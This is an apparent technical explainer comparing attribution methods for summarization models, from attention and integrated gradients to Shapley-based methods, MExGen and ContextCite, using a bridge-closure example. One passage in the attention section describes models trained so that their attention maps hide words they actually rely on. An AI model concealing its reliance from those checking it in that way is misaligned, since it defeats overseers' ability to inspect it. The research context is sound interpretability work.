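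Reading attention weights as importance requires two assumptions. The first is that the vector at a position represents the word at that position. Bastings and Filippova point out that the vector may already have mixed in information from other words, so the vector at "closure" could carry some of the information about "summer". The second is that a large weight means a large effect, but the effect also depends on the vector. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 adds less to the average than a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 1.

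Transformers, the type of network behind BART and today's chat models, have many sets of attention weights, called heads, in every layer. Someone has to choose which heads to display or how to average them.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an input changes slightly. Each source word enters the network as an embedding xᵢ. Let f(x) be a number taken from the output, such as the logit of "summer", the raw score that the model later converts into a probability. The gradient ∇ᵢf has one value for each dimension of the embedding, and there are two common ways to reduce it to a single score:

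gradient norm(i) = ‖∇ᵢf(x)‖

gradient × input(i) = ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ

The norm, or length, of the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word. Gradient × input estimates the word's contribution as the amount f would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. This score can be negative. For "summer", the word "spring" in sentence 1 should get a negative score, since removing that sentence made "summer" more likely. A norm is never negative, so a display based on norms would colour "spring" and "summer" alike.

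Gradient × input assumes that the output changes in a straight line as the embedding shrinks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how this fails with a one-input function:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so both scores are 0, even though the input produced the entire output. Something similar could happen when a summarizer gives a word a probability close to 1, because small changes to the source then barely affect that probability.

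Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline x′ that represents missing information. For text, this is often a set of all-zero embeddings or a row of mask symbols. The method moves from the baseline to the real input in a straight line and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢf(x′ + a(x − x′)) da

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is how much the output rose.

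This is a case of a general property called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

Suppose the logit of "summer" is 7 with the bridge item and 2 with the baseline, while the prefix stays fixed. The word scores then add up to 5. If the scores for the words in sentence 3 add up to 4, a display can show that the sentence accounts for 4 of the 5 points. Attention weights, by contrast, always add up to 1, regardless of how much the output changed.

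Completeness allows more than one way to divide the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), which rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits x₁ with the whole rise, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be added, gives each input half. Both divisions are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective. The same problem arises when a summary statement depends on two source sentences together.

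A program can't compute the integral exactly, so it averages the gradient at typically 20 to 300 points along the path. This approximation can be poor in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised blocks. The choice of blocks can change abruptly as the embeddings move along the path, and the gradient does not capture the effect of that change. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in the logit for one such model, OLMoE. The median gap was 56% of the change with 20 points, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Forcing the model to keep the blocks used for the real input reduced the gap at 200 points to 17%.

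The rankings were still useful. On short answers to trivia-style questions, deleting tokens in the order of their scores beat random orders for 91% of the words tested, and the size of the gap was only weakly related to how well a ranking did. So for a mixture-of-experts summarizer, a claim like "four of the five points" would be unsafe even if the method ranked the right sentence first.

The choice of f also affects the scores. Nguyen scored the same prompts three times, using the logit, the probability and the log probability of the same output word. The rank correlations between the resulting lists were only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The bridge item illustrates a possible reason, since sentence 1 might lower the probability of "summer" without affecting its logit, by raising the logit of "spring".

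### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit of the chosen word, calls it relevance and passes it backwards through the network. Each neuron j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

R(i ← j) = (zᵢ × wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢ is the activation of the lower neuron, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection, and zⱼ is the total that arrives at neuron j. The full rule also adds a small constant to avoid division by zero and spreads out the neuron's bias term. If two neurons contribute 3 and −1 to a total of 2, and the upper neuron has a relevance of 4, they receive relevances of 6 and −2, which still add up to 4. At the bottom of the network, the program adds up the relevance over the dimensions of each word's embedding.

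The method assumes that a sensible division at every neuron produces a sensible division overall. It also needs a rule for each type of layer, and some of these rules are debatable. For example, recurrent networks often multiply a vector of information by a "gate", a vector of values between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the information gets through. The usual rule gives all the relevance to the information and none to the gate, so a word that matters mainly because it opens a gate for another word receives no relevance at that step.

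Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that two networks can return the same output for every input and still get different LRP scores, because the scores depend on how the network carries out the calculation. Gradients and integrated gradients don't have this problem. But Bastings and Filippova cite a comparison on text classification in which LRP worked better than gradient-based methods.

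### From words to phrases and sentences

Scattered coloured words are hard to read, so a display usually combines them into larger units such as sentences. A sentence's score can be the sum, the average or the highest of its word scores, and this choice can change which sentence ranks first. The invented scores below are for the word "shut" in the bridge summary.

| Sentence | Words | Sum | Mean | Highest word |
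|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the vote) | 18 | **0.90** | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 2 (the cracks) | 11 | 0.44 | 0.04 | **0.30** |
| 3 (the shop owners) | 14 | 0.84 | **0.06** | 0.15 |
| 4 (the traffic) | 11 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Sentence 1 has the highest sum, partly because it is the longest. Sentence 3 has the highest mean. Sentence 2 has the highest single-word score, for "cracks", so an error in that one score could change the result.

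With integrated gradients, summing the word scores in each sentence has the advantage of preserving completeness, meaning that the sentence scores still add up to the change in the output. Means and maxima do not preserve it. But positive and negative scores can cancel in a sum. Suppose that, for "summer", the word "until" in sentence 1 scores 0.5, "spring" scores −0.6, and the other words score 0. The sentence's total is −0.1, so it looks almost irrelevant, although two of its words had strong effects. Adding absolute values gives 1.1, which reflects the size of those effects but not their direction.

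Relation triples can share words. "Harwick council voted" belongs to both the triple about the bridge and the one about parking fees. If a program adds up the word scores for each triple, it counts those three words twice, and the triple scores no longer add up to the right total.

A program may also need to combine scores across summary words. The log-probability of "until summer" is the log-probability of "until" plus that of "summer" after "until". Integrated gradients are linear, so with the same baseline and a fixed prefix, the scores for the phrase are the sum of the scores for its two words. Averaging over a whole summary is riskier because it mixes evidence for "cracked" with evidence for "summer".

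### Fifty nearly identical maps

An early attempt to apply LRP to summaries gave strange results. In *Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization*, Tuckey, Broda and Russo (2019) trained a recurrent network to summarize CNN/DailyMail articles. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and carries its memory forward as a vector, and this one also had an attention mechanism for looking back at the source. It read the first 400 words of each article and wrote 200. Because its text often became repetitive, the researchers computed relevance for only the first 50 words it wrote, producing one map of the source for each word.

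The 50 maps were almost the same. For an article about a plane crash, the map for "the", the second word of the summary, hardly differed from the map for "investigation", the 25th. Neither highlighted "video" in the source, though much of the summary was about a video. But the attention weights changed drastically from one summary word to the next. Tuckey and colleagues describe the maps and the attention weights as uncorrelated, but give no figure.

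They then blocked the relevance that reached the source through the attention mechanism, and the maps barely changed. They attribute this to most of the information going directly from the encoder's memory to the decoder, with attention making only small adjustments. If so, the identical maps might be partly right, because a model that uses the same compressed memory of the article at every step could depend on much the same source words throughout.

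To check the 50 maps, the researchers averaged each source word's absolute relevance across them and ranked the words. They then deleted the top-ranked words and, as a control, the lowest-ranked ones. For the plane crash article, deleting the top words reduced the summary to a repeated placeholder for unknown words, while deleting the lowest-ranked 7% left recognisable sentences about the video. For an article about executions, deleting the top 7% did no clearly greater damage than deleting the bottom 7%. The maps for the two articles looked equally convincing, and only the deletion test showed that those for the plane crash article deserved more trust.

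The summarizer was very weak, which limits how far these results extend. It got facts wrong, replaced rare words with common ones and repeated itself. Tuckey and colleagues themselves say that its output was far from valid summaries. With about 21 million parameters, it was nearly 400 times smaller than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in some recent attribution experiments. A model that writes the same sentence twice gives its maps little reason to differ, so there is no basis for expecting 50 identical maps from BART or a current language model. (*Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* compares several of these methods on BART.)

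The test was also lenient, because its control was to delete the lowest-ranked words, which should do less damage than deleting random ones. The researchers illustrate the outcomes with examples but don't count how many articles passed. They tested the average of 50 maps, so the experiment can't show whether the map for any particular word was right.

### Is attention an explanation?

The mismatch between relevance and attention was part of a wider dispute that began in the same year. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention weights in two ways, mostly on recurrent networks that classify texts. First, they compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. The weights agreed only weakly with these two measures, which agreed well with each other. Second, they changed the weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed,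 both by shuffling them and by searching for weights as different as possible from the originals. They often found very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. They argued that if two contradictory heatmaps fit the same prediction, there is little reason to accept the original as its explanation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this experiment separates the weights from the parameters that compute them. A trained model might never produce the shuffled weights for that text, so they are not a real alternative account of how it works. As a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a model to produce different weights itself. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that these weights performed less reliably than the ordinary ones, which suggests the ordinary weights capture something real about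 the task. But the training also produced some workable alternatives, which Bastings and Filippova take as a sign that attention isn't always faithful.

The disagreement is partly about what "explanation" means. According to *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021), Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention could serve as a plausible explanation, and that its value otherwise depends on the dataset and the model. Comparing attribution scores with readers' eye movements also tests plausibility. Faithfulness is harder to defend. Bastings and Filippova describe an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put little attention on certain words while still relying on them, so an attention heatmap would not highlight those words for someone checking the model.

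Text classification may also be a poor test of whether attention explains a model's output. Bastings and Filippova report that random attention weights hardly affect a classifier, while replacing the weights with uniform ones badly damages a translation system. Weights that a model barely needs can hardly explain its output, but they might still explain the output of a model that depends on them. Even in translation, gradient-based scores matched words with their translations better than attention did.

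Bastings and Filippova therefore question why anyone would start with attention when measuring the importance of input words. Gradients take into account the whole calculation, from the input embeddings to the output, and need only one backward pass through the network. This seems the strongest point in the dispute, since it holds even if attention is sometimes faithful. Gradients can still be plainly wrong, as they are for the flat function above.

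*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies language models told not to use a certain word, and compares cases where the model obeyed with cases where it used the word anyway. When the word was a very likely continuation, average attention on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.012 if the model obeyed and 0.011 if it didn't. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. An attention heatmap would therefore look much the same whether or not the instruction worked.

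### Attention heads in a summarizer

Summarization falls between classification and translation because the model has to use the source, but few summary words have a single counterpart in it. *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?* (Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2019) examined the attention heads of a transformer trained on CNN/DailyMail, with 32 heads in the encoder and another 32 through which the decoder attended to the source. Many encoder heads attended to neighbouring words. Some decoder heads seemed to specialise in people, organisations or places, and one that picks out places would be useful in a display.

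The heads were only partly specialised, and their roles were not stable across training runs. Named entities made up about 10% of the words in the articles and received up to about 30% of a head's attention, so even for the most specialised heads, most of their attention went to other words. When Baan and colleagues retrained the same model from a different random starting point, no location head emerged.

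In a follow-up, *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019), the same team switched off one head at a time and generated summaries for 1,000 articles. Apart from a head specially trained to copy words, no single head made a statistically significant difference to ROUGE-1. They then trained the model to use as few heads as possible. This removed 34 of the 64 heads, including the location head, and ROUGE-1 fell from 38.76 to 38.67. Almost half of the remaining heads attended to relative positions, such as the next word, so a reader would learn very little about the news from a coloured map of them.

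Baan and colleagues also tried to make the heads easier to interpret by replacing the exponential formula for the weights with sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero. The heads became more specialised, and switching off any one of nine heads now changed ROUGE-1 significantly. Although the heatmaps were cleaner, most of the heads were still unnecessary, and pruning could remove 43 of the 64, more than in the original model.

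A head can influence the wording of summaries even if switching it off leaves the average ROUGE score unchanged. The model's two training runs had nearly identical average scores, 38.76 and 38.81, but their scores on individual articles differed by eight points on average. Switching off the location head might likewise change which places some summaries mention without changing the average. To find out, one would have to compare the summaries produced with and without the head, or measure the probability of the original summary in each case. The pruning results are good evidence that many heads are redundant, but weaker evidence about what any head contributed to a given summary.

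### Methods for current language models

If heads differ this much in usefulness, averaging them all equally is a poor default. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn how much to rely on each head. Their method, AT2, first adds up the attention that a head gives to the tokens of a source sentence s and averages it over the tokens of the output. It then combines the heads:

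score(s) = Σₕ θₕ × attentionₕ(s)

The coefficients θ come from removal experiments. For each of 2,000 training examples, the researchers hid 32 random selections of source tokens and recorded how the probability of the model's output changed. They then chose the coefficients that best predicted those changes. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but only once, and AT2 can then score new texts without hiding any tokens.

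For the phrase "until summer", suppose one head gives sentence 1 a weight of 0.6 and sentence 3 a weight of 0.1, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.5. Plain averaging yields 0.35 for sentence 1 and 0.30 for sentence 3, so sentence 1 wrongly ranks first. If the second head proved much better in training at predicting the effects of removal, the coefficients might be 0.1 and 0.9. Sentence 1 then scores 0.15 and sentence 3 scores 0.46.

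Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using CNN/DailyMail summaries and three question-answering datasets. Averaged over the four datasets, AT2 beat both gradient norms and plain averages of attention. It did about as well as methods that run dozens of removals for every text, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging did badly. Coefficients trained on general instructions worked nearly as well as those trained on the task itself. Scoring took less than half as long as running the model once. These are the most relevant results for summarization with current types of model, though the averages combine summarization with question answering.

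AT2 can still mislead in the bridge example. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that attention serves all the model's predictions, including words it doesn't end up writing. A model choosing between "spring" and "summer" probably attends to the evidence for both. Sentence 1 could therefore get a high score for "summer" even though removing the sentence makes "summer" more likely. AT2 also treats source tokens separately, so it can't represent two sentences that matter only in combination.

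HETA tries to make up for the weaknesses of attention and gradients by combining several measurements. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, give each earlier token i this score for the next token:

score(i) = Mᵢ × (0.5 × Sᵢ + 0.5 × Iᵢ)

M traces attention through the layers to the word being predicted, using the size of the vectors as well as the weights. S measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes, which can reveal influence where the gradient is close to zero. I measures how much masking the token changes the model's predictions. Because M multiplies the rest, a token gets a high score only if attention connects it to the prediction.

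Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on question answering, on biographies and on passages where distracting sentences separate two related words. None of these tasks is summarization. On the passages with distracting sentences, using the model GPT-J, HETA scored 10.3 on a faithfulness measure, and the best of nine other methods scored 2.05. The team also built a test that joins a story to a science passage and measures how much of the score falls on the relevant passage. By their definition the result can't exceed 1, because the scores for each text add up to 1, but they report values as high as 5.10. They must have rescaled the values without saying so, which makes the figures hard to interpret beyond how they rank the methods.

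Computing time and memory are a further obstacle for summaries. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that HETA needs more of both than other methods and is less efficient on long texts. The masking step alone takes an extra run of the model for every source token, and a news article can easily have a thousand tokens.

Jacobian Scopes are much cheaper, since each needs only one backward pass. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, start from y, the last vector the model computes before it assigns scores to the words in its vocabulary. The influence of token t is

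influence(t) = ‖vᵀJₜ‖, where Jₜ = ∂y/∂xₜ

The matrix Jₜ describes how a small change to the token's embedding changes y, and the vector v selects which change in y to measure. Semantic Scope uses the vector for one target word, so its score is the gradient norm of that word's logit. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a change in y most strongly affects the whole distribution over next words. Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself and measures the token's influence on the model's confidence.

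Liu and colleagues tested the scopes on predicting the last word of a passage and on German–English translation, using six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They blanked out the top-scored tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. Fisher or Temperature Scope did significantly better than the best older gradient method in 10 of 12 comparisons, although neither uses the target word. Many of the gains were small. On last-word prediction with the smallest Llama model, blanking out random tokens scored 0.26, gradient × input scored 1.28 and Fisher Scope scored 1.32. Integrated gradients did best in one comparison, on translation.

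The experiments did not include summaries, and how useful the scopes would be there depends on what the reader wants to know. When a model gives substantial probability to both "spring" and "summer", Fisher Scope should highlight the source words that affect the choice between them, probably including both "until spring" in sentence 1 and "until summer" in sentence 3. A reader checking whether the date is reliable would see both candidates, but one tracing the error would still have to work out which phrase pushed the model towards "summer", because the score is a norm and has no sign.

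## Scores obtained by removing parts of the source

Perturbation methods change the source, run the summarizer again and record how the output changes. They don't need access to the model's internals, so they also work on commercial chat models whose weights are secret. However, they require running the model many times. Someone must also choose which pieces to remove together, and this choice can determine whether a sentence gets a high score or none.

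### Removing one unit at a time

Leave-one-out, the simplest method, removes each unit by itself:

score(i) = v(full source) − v(source without i)

Here v is a number taken from the output, such as the probability of the summary or of one phrase in it. The earlier deletion table for "summer" was a leave-one-out calculation. Leave-one-out needs one model run per unit, plus one for the full source.

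Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that no method can beat leave-one-out at finding the one sentence whose removal does the most damage, since that is what it measures. The three sentences it ranks highest may not be the three whose joint removal does the most damage, because the effect of removing sentences together can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

### Two sentences that state the same fact

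Suppose an article says in its opening and again near the end that a bridge will close until spring. The summary has these probabilities, depending on which of the two sentences the source contains:

| Sentences kept | Probability of the summary |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 |
| Only the first | 0.9 |
| Only the second | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

Leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. A display based on these scores would highlight neither sentence, although the summary depends heavily on their content.

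The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this. Imagine starting with an empty source and adding the units one at a time. A unit's Shapley value is the average rise in v when it arrives, taken over all possible orders. If the first sentence arrives first, it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and the second then adds nothing. In the opposite order the second sentence gets the whole rise. Each therefore scores (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4. For n units, the general formula is

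φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of units that leaves out i. The values always add up to the difference between the full and the empty source, here 0.8, which is the same completeness property that integrated gradients have.

Whether 0.4 is a better score than 0 depends on the purpose. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) applies the same calculation to two AI models that behave identically. Each gets half the credit, which the paper considers a defect because the scores don't show that either model could be removed without loss. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which is about choosing what to cut from a prompt, instead treats redundancy as a case where leave-one-out fails. A program that cuts every sentence that scores zero would cut both copies and lose the fact.

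Shapley values have a limitation too, because they can give two sentences the same colour whether the sentences are interchangeable or each is useless without the other. Suppose the summary needs both sentences, so that its probability is 0.9 with both and 0.1 otherwise. Leave-one-out now gives each sentence 0.8, but the Shapley values are again 0.4 and 0.4.

Repeated facts are common in some kinds of document. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined questions about long PDFs with charts and tables. For 19.5% of 154 questions, the document stated a needed fact outside the location the benchmark listed as evidence. In a slightly larger sample, this was true for 14 of 26 questions about financial reports.

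They then took questions that a model had answered correctly and whose evidence also appeared outside the listed location, and hid the evidence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still gave the right answer 86% of the time when they hid only the listed location, but 31% of the time when they hid every copy. The figures for GPT-6.1 Sol were 94% and 53%. Across four models, between 41% and 56% of the answers stayed correct when only the listed location was hidden but became wrong when every copy was hidden. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 questions per model, and the task was question answering, but the effect is large. Leave-one-out would have missed the model's dependence on the fact in about half of these cases.

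Yuan and colleagues add that hiding every copy of the fact doesn't show which copy the model used. Shapley values don't show this either. They assign 0.4 to each copy because the four probabilities are symmetric, and would do so even if the model had taken the fact entirely from the opening.

Exact Shapley values are also impractical to compute for most texts, because the calculation requires v for every subset of units. A 32-sentence article has about 4.3 billion subsets of sentences.

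### Fitting a linear model to a sample

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a 2016 method for explaining classifiers, works from a sample of subsets:

1. Make many versions of the source, each with some units removed at random. Describe each version by a list z, with 1 for every unit kept and 0 for every unit removed.
2. Run the model on each version and record v(z).
3. Fit a linear model, v(z) ≈ b + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, and use the weights w as scores.

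The fit minimises the squared errors, with a function π that makes some versions count more than others:

Σ π(z) × (b + w·z − v(z))²

LIME sets π so that versions close to the original count most. Kernel SHAP, a related method, chooses π so that the weights become estimates of the Shapley values:

π(z) = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

Here k is the number of units kept and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. For the four-sentence bridge item, each version with one or three sentences has a weight of 0.25, and each version with two has a weight of 0.125. The formula divides by zero for the full and the empty source, so in practice the linear model must match those two exactly.

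If all four versions in the duplicate example count equally, the best fit has b = 0.3 and a weight of 0.4 for each sentence, the same as the Shapley values. The fit is poor. It predicts 1.1 with both sentences, 0.7 with either one alone and 0.3 with neither, so every prediction is off by 0.2, and 1.1 is not a possible probability. These errors show that a sum of separate effects describes the model badly, but a display that shows only the weights hides them.

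With more than two copies, the equally weighted linear fit and the Shapley values give different scores. Each of three copies gets 0.27 as its Shapley value and 0.2 from the linear fit, while each of five copies gets 0.16 and 0.05. A copy affects the output only when all the others are missing. With five copies, if the program removes each sentence with probability one half, the other four are all missing in only one version out of 16. A fact that the article keeps repeating can therefore get very faint highlights. In RTSum, by contrast, repetition raises the scores.

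### MExGen, from sentences down to phrases

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, adapted these methods to long sources and to models that return only text. Their framework, MExGen, splits the source into paragraphs, sentences, phrases or words. It scores large units first and divides only the important ones further, so it doesn't have to test every phrase.

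Standard software finds the sentences and words. To find phrases, MExGen uses a parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. It starts at the root, usually the main verb, and keeps branches of ten words or fewer whole. It divides longer branches the same way, then rejoins some of the fragments in a second pass. In sentence 1 of the bridge item, this should separate "until spring" from "to raise parking fees".

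To choose which sentences to divide, MExGen rescales the scores to lie between −1 and 1 and takes at most three sentences whose absolute scores exceed a threshold. The leave-one-out scores for "summer" were −0.24, 0.02, 0.54 and 0.01. Dividing them by the largest gives −0.44, 0.04, 1 and 0.02. With a threshold of one third, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues used for one of their summarizers, MExGen divides sentences 1 and 3 into phrases and scores the phrases alongside the undivided sentences. With the threshold of one half that they used for another summarizer, it would divide only sentence 3, and the reader would not learn that "until spring" had the opposite effect.

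The first round can also miss influential phrases. A sentence may score close to zero if the source repeats it elsewhere or if its phrases have opposite effects. MExGen would then leave the sentence whole, and the second round would not score its phrases separately.

MExGen can use several scoring methods, including plain leave-one-out. L-SHAP is a local version of the Shapley value:

score(s) = Σ [v(source without A) − v(source without A and s)] / Z(|A|)

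The sum runs over sets A of up to K units that lie within M places of unit s, and Z(|A|) is the number of such sets with the same size as A. Monteiro Paes and colleagues set both M and K to 2. A sentence in the middle of an article then has four neighbours, which give one empty set, four single-sentence sets and six pairs. L-SHAP averages the effect of removing s over the sets of each size, then adds the three averages.

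If two adjacent sentences away from the edges of the article state the same fact, the first scores 0.6 under this method. Removing it has no effect while all its neighbours remain. When one of its four neighbours is also removed, the average effect is 0.8 / 4 = 0.2, because only one of them is the other copy. When two are also removed, the average is 0.4, because three of the six possible pairs include the other copy. A sentence that alone carried the fact would score 0.8 in all three cases, for a total of 2.4.

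If the copies are three or more sentences apart, L-SHAP gives both a score of 0, as leave-one-out does. This weakness matters for summaries because news articles often repeat their opening fact many paragraphs later.

C-LIME (constrained LIME) fits a linear model by minimising the weighted sum of squared errors given above, with tighter limits on the sample:

number of versions = 10 × number of units; units removed per version ≤ 3

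C-LIME removes at most three units from the source at a time. It gives each number of removed units, from zero to three, the same total weight and splits that weight equally among the versions with that many units removed. By default, LIME makes thousands of versions regardless of the source's length and may remove almost everything. C-LIME keeps its versions close to the original, which should make the scores more accurate for the text the model read.

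Unlike L-SHAP, C-LIME can remove two distant copies together, but it rarely does. It makes 320 versions of a 32-sentence article. Even if each version left out three sentences, only about two versions would be expected to lack both copies, so whether the copies get any credit depends largely on luck.

### Turning text into a number

All these methods need a number, but a summarizer returns text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call a function that makes the conversion a scalarizer. If the model reveals its probabilities, the natural choice is the average log-probability of the original summary given the changed source:

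Log Prob = (1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, changed source)

Many commercial models don't provide enough of their probabilities for this. For these models, MExGen generates a new summary from each changed source and compares it with the original summary. The study tested five ways to compare them.

| Scalarizer | How it compares the two summaries |
|---|---|
| Sim | Cosine similarity between their embeddings |
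| BERT | BERTScore, which matches their words by meaning in context |
| BART | Probability that a separate BART model would write the original summary if given the new one |
| SUMM | Almost the same calculation with a summarization model, taken from the SHAP software library |
| Log NLI | Log-odds that one summary implies the other, according to a model trained to judge this |

Comparing texts can miss small influences. Suppose removing a sentence lowers the probability of "summer" from 0.60 to 0.45, and the summarizer always picks the most likely word. If "summer" is still the most likely, the new summary is identical and every text-based scalarizer shows no effect, whereas Log Prob shows the drop. Sim can also understate a change in meaning. If the new summary replaces "summer" with "spring", it makes a different claim, but nine words out of ten are the same, so Sim would probably change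 little. Log NLI seems most likely to detect this change, since the two summaries contradict each other.

Log Prob can also score the words "until summer" alone, while the text-based scalarizers compare whole summaries. A reader tracing one doubtful phrase in a closed model's output would need a more specific test, such as whether the phrase still appears after part of the source is removed.

The choice of scalarizer changes which parts of the source rank highest. Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed rank correlations between the resulting scores, where 1 means the same order. The correlation between BERT and SUMM scores was 0.75 on XSum summaries and 0.83 on a question-answering task. Log Prob scores clearly differed from the rest. BERT scores were the closest to them on XSum, so BERT is a reasonable substitute when probabilities are unavailable.

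### How well MExGen's scores predict the effect of removal

To compare methods, Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran a deletion test in small steps and plotted the fall in an output score. They summarized each curve by the area under it until 20% of the tokens were gone. A larger area means the method ranked more influential text at the top.

The main baseline was PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default method for text, which groups tokens into clusters and gives every token in a cluster the same score. It used at least as many model runs as L-SHAP or C-LIME. The summarizers were DistilBart, a smaller version of BART, and Flan-UL2, which has 20 billion parameters. Each figure is an average over 100 articles.

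| Dataset and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSum, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/DailyMail, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |

The areas for the two models are on different scales because the researchers used Log Prob for DistilBart and SUMM for Flan-UL2. In every row, one of MExGen's methods came first. The lead over PartitionSHAP was large with DistilBart but only about one point with Flan-UL2, which is bigger and closer to the models in use today.

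Leave-one-out did surprisingly well with DistilBart. C-LIME used about ten times as many runs but scored only 0.6 points higher on XSum and 0.3 higher on CNN/DailyMail. With Flan-UL2, the extra runs added about three points. Leave-one-out does badly when the source states a fact twice, so either such repetition mattered little in these articles or the other methods also missed most of it.

Part of MExGen's lead over PartitionSHAP could come from its units, since PartitionSHAP forms its own clusters. But CaptumLIME, a version of LIME in the Captum software library, used the same sentences and phrases as MExGen, and MExGen's C-LIME still ranked them better for DistilBart's summaries of XSum articles. This suggests that keeping the changes small helps.

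The result of such a test also depends on how the tester measures the output. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested DistilBart on XSum with Log Prob or the BART scalarizer, scores computed with the same scalarizer generally did best. A method can thus look more faithful because the test uses the quantity it was built to explain. The main comparison was fair in this respect, as it used the quantities that PartitionSHAP and CaptumLIME explain. Scores based on Log Prob also did well when the test used a different scalarizer, so the researchers recommend it wherever the model's probabilities are available. In their user study, where people judged the highlights by eye, the results favoured BERT.

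### ContextCite and random halves of the source

ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) also fits a linear model but removes far more text at a time. It keeps or drops each sentence with equal probability, so each version of the source is missing about half the article. In most of the experiments, 32 versions were enough, even for a 98-sentence article on Antarctica.

A linear model with 98 weights would normally need at least 98 examples. ContextCite gets by with fewer because a summary statement usually depends on only a few sentences. It fits the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that adds a penalty for large weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero:

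Σ (b + w·z − y)² + λ × Σ |wᵢ|

When k out of n sentences matter, the number of versions needed grows roughly with k × log n. For the same k, going from 32 sentences to 1,000 only about doubles the versions needed. The number of sentences that matter therefore has a much larger effect than the length of the document. A statement such as "the report criticises the council throughout" might depend on dozens of sentences, and 32 versions would probably not be enough to find them.

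The target y is the logit of the statement's probability, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a linear model fitted to the probability itself can predict values below 0 or above 1. In the duplicate example, a fit to the logits (without the LASSO penalty) gives each sentence a weight of 2.2. Converted back to probabilities, its predictions are 0.96 with both sentences, 0.75 with either one and 0.25 with neither. These values are now possible, but the prediction still rises when the second copy is added, although the model's actual probability does not.

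Removing random halves of the source makes repeated information easier to detect. When a fact appears twice, about a quarter of the versions (eight out of 32) lack both copies, compared with at most two of C-LIME's 320. Cohen-Wang and colleagues still list repeated information as a likely cause of failure, since the output changes only when every copy is gone. They suggest a check that any display could include. The program leaves a few versions of the source out of the scoring, uses the scores to predict the results for those versions, and compares the predictions with what the model does. If the predictions are poor, readers should not trust the highlights.

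The researchers tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles, averaging 32.4 sentences, and on two question-answering datasets. They scored each output sentence separately and ran the deletion test on the top one, three or five source sentences. With 32 versions of the source, ContextCite matched or beat average attention, gradient norms, embedding similarity and leave-one-out. Average attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. The sentences ContextCite picked were also more influential than those Kernel SHAP picked, especially with few versions.

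A second measure checked whether the scores predict the effects of removing random sets of sentences. ContextCite also did well on this measure when it scored sentences. Its predictions were worse when it scored single words, perhaps because words depend more strongly on one another and a statement draws on more of them. This supports MExGen's approach of scoring words or phrases last, and only in a few sentences.

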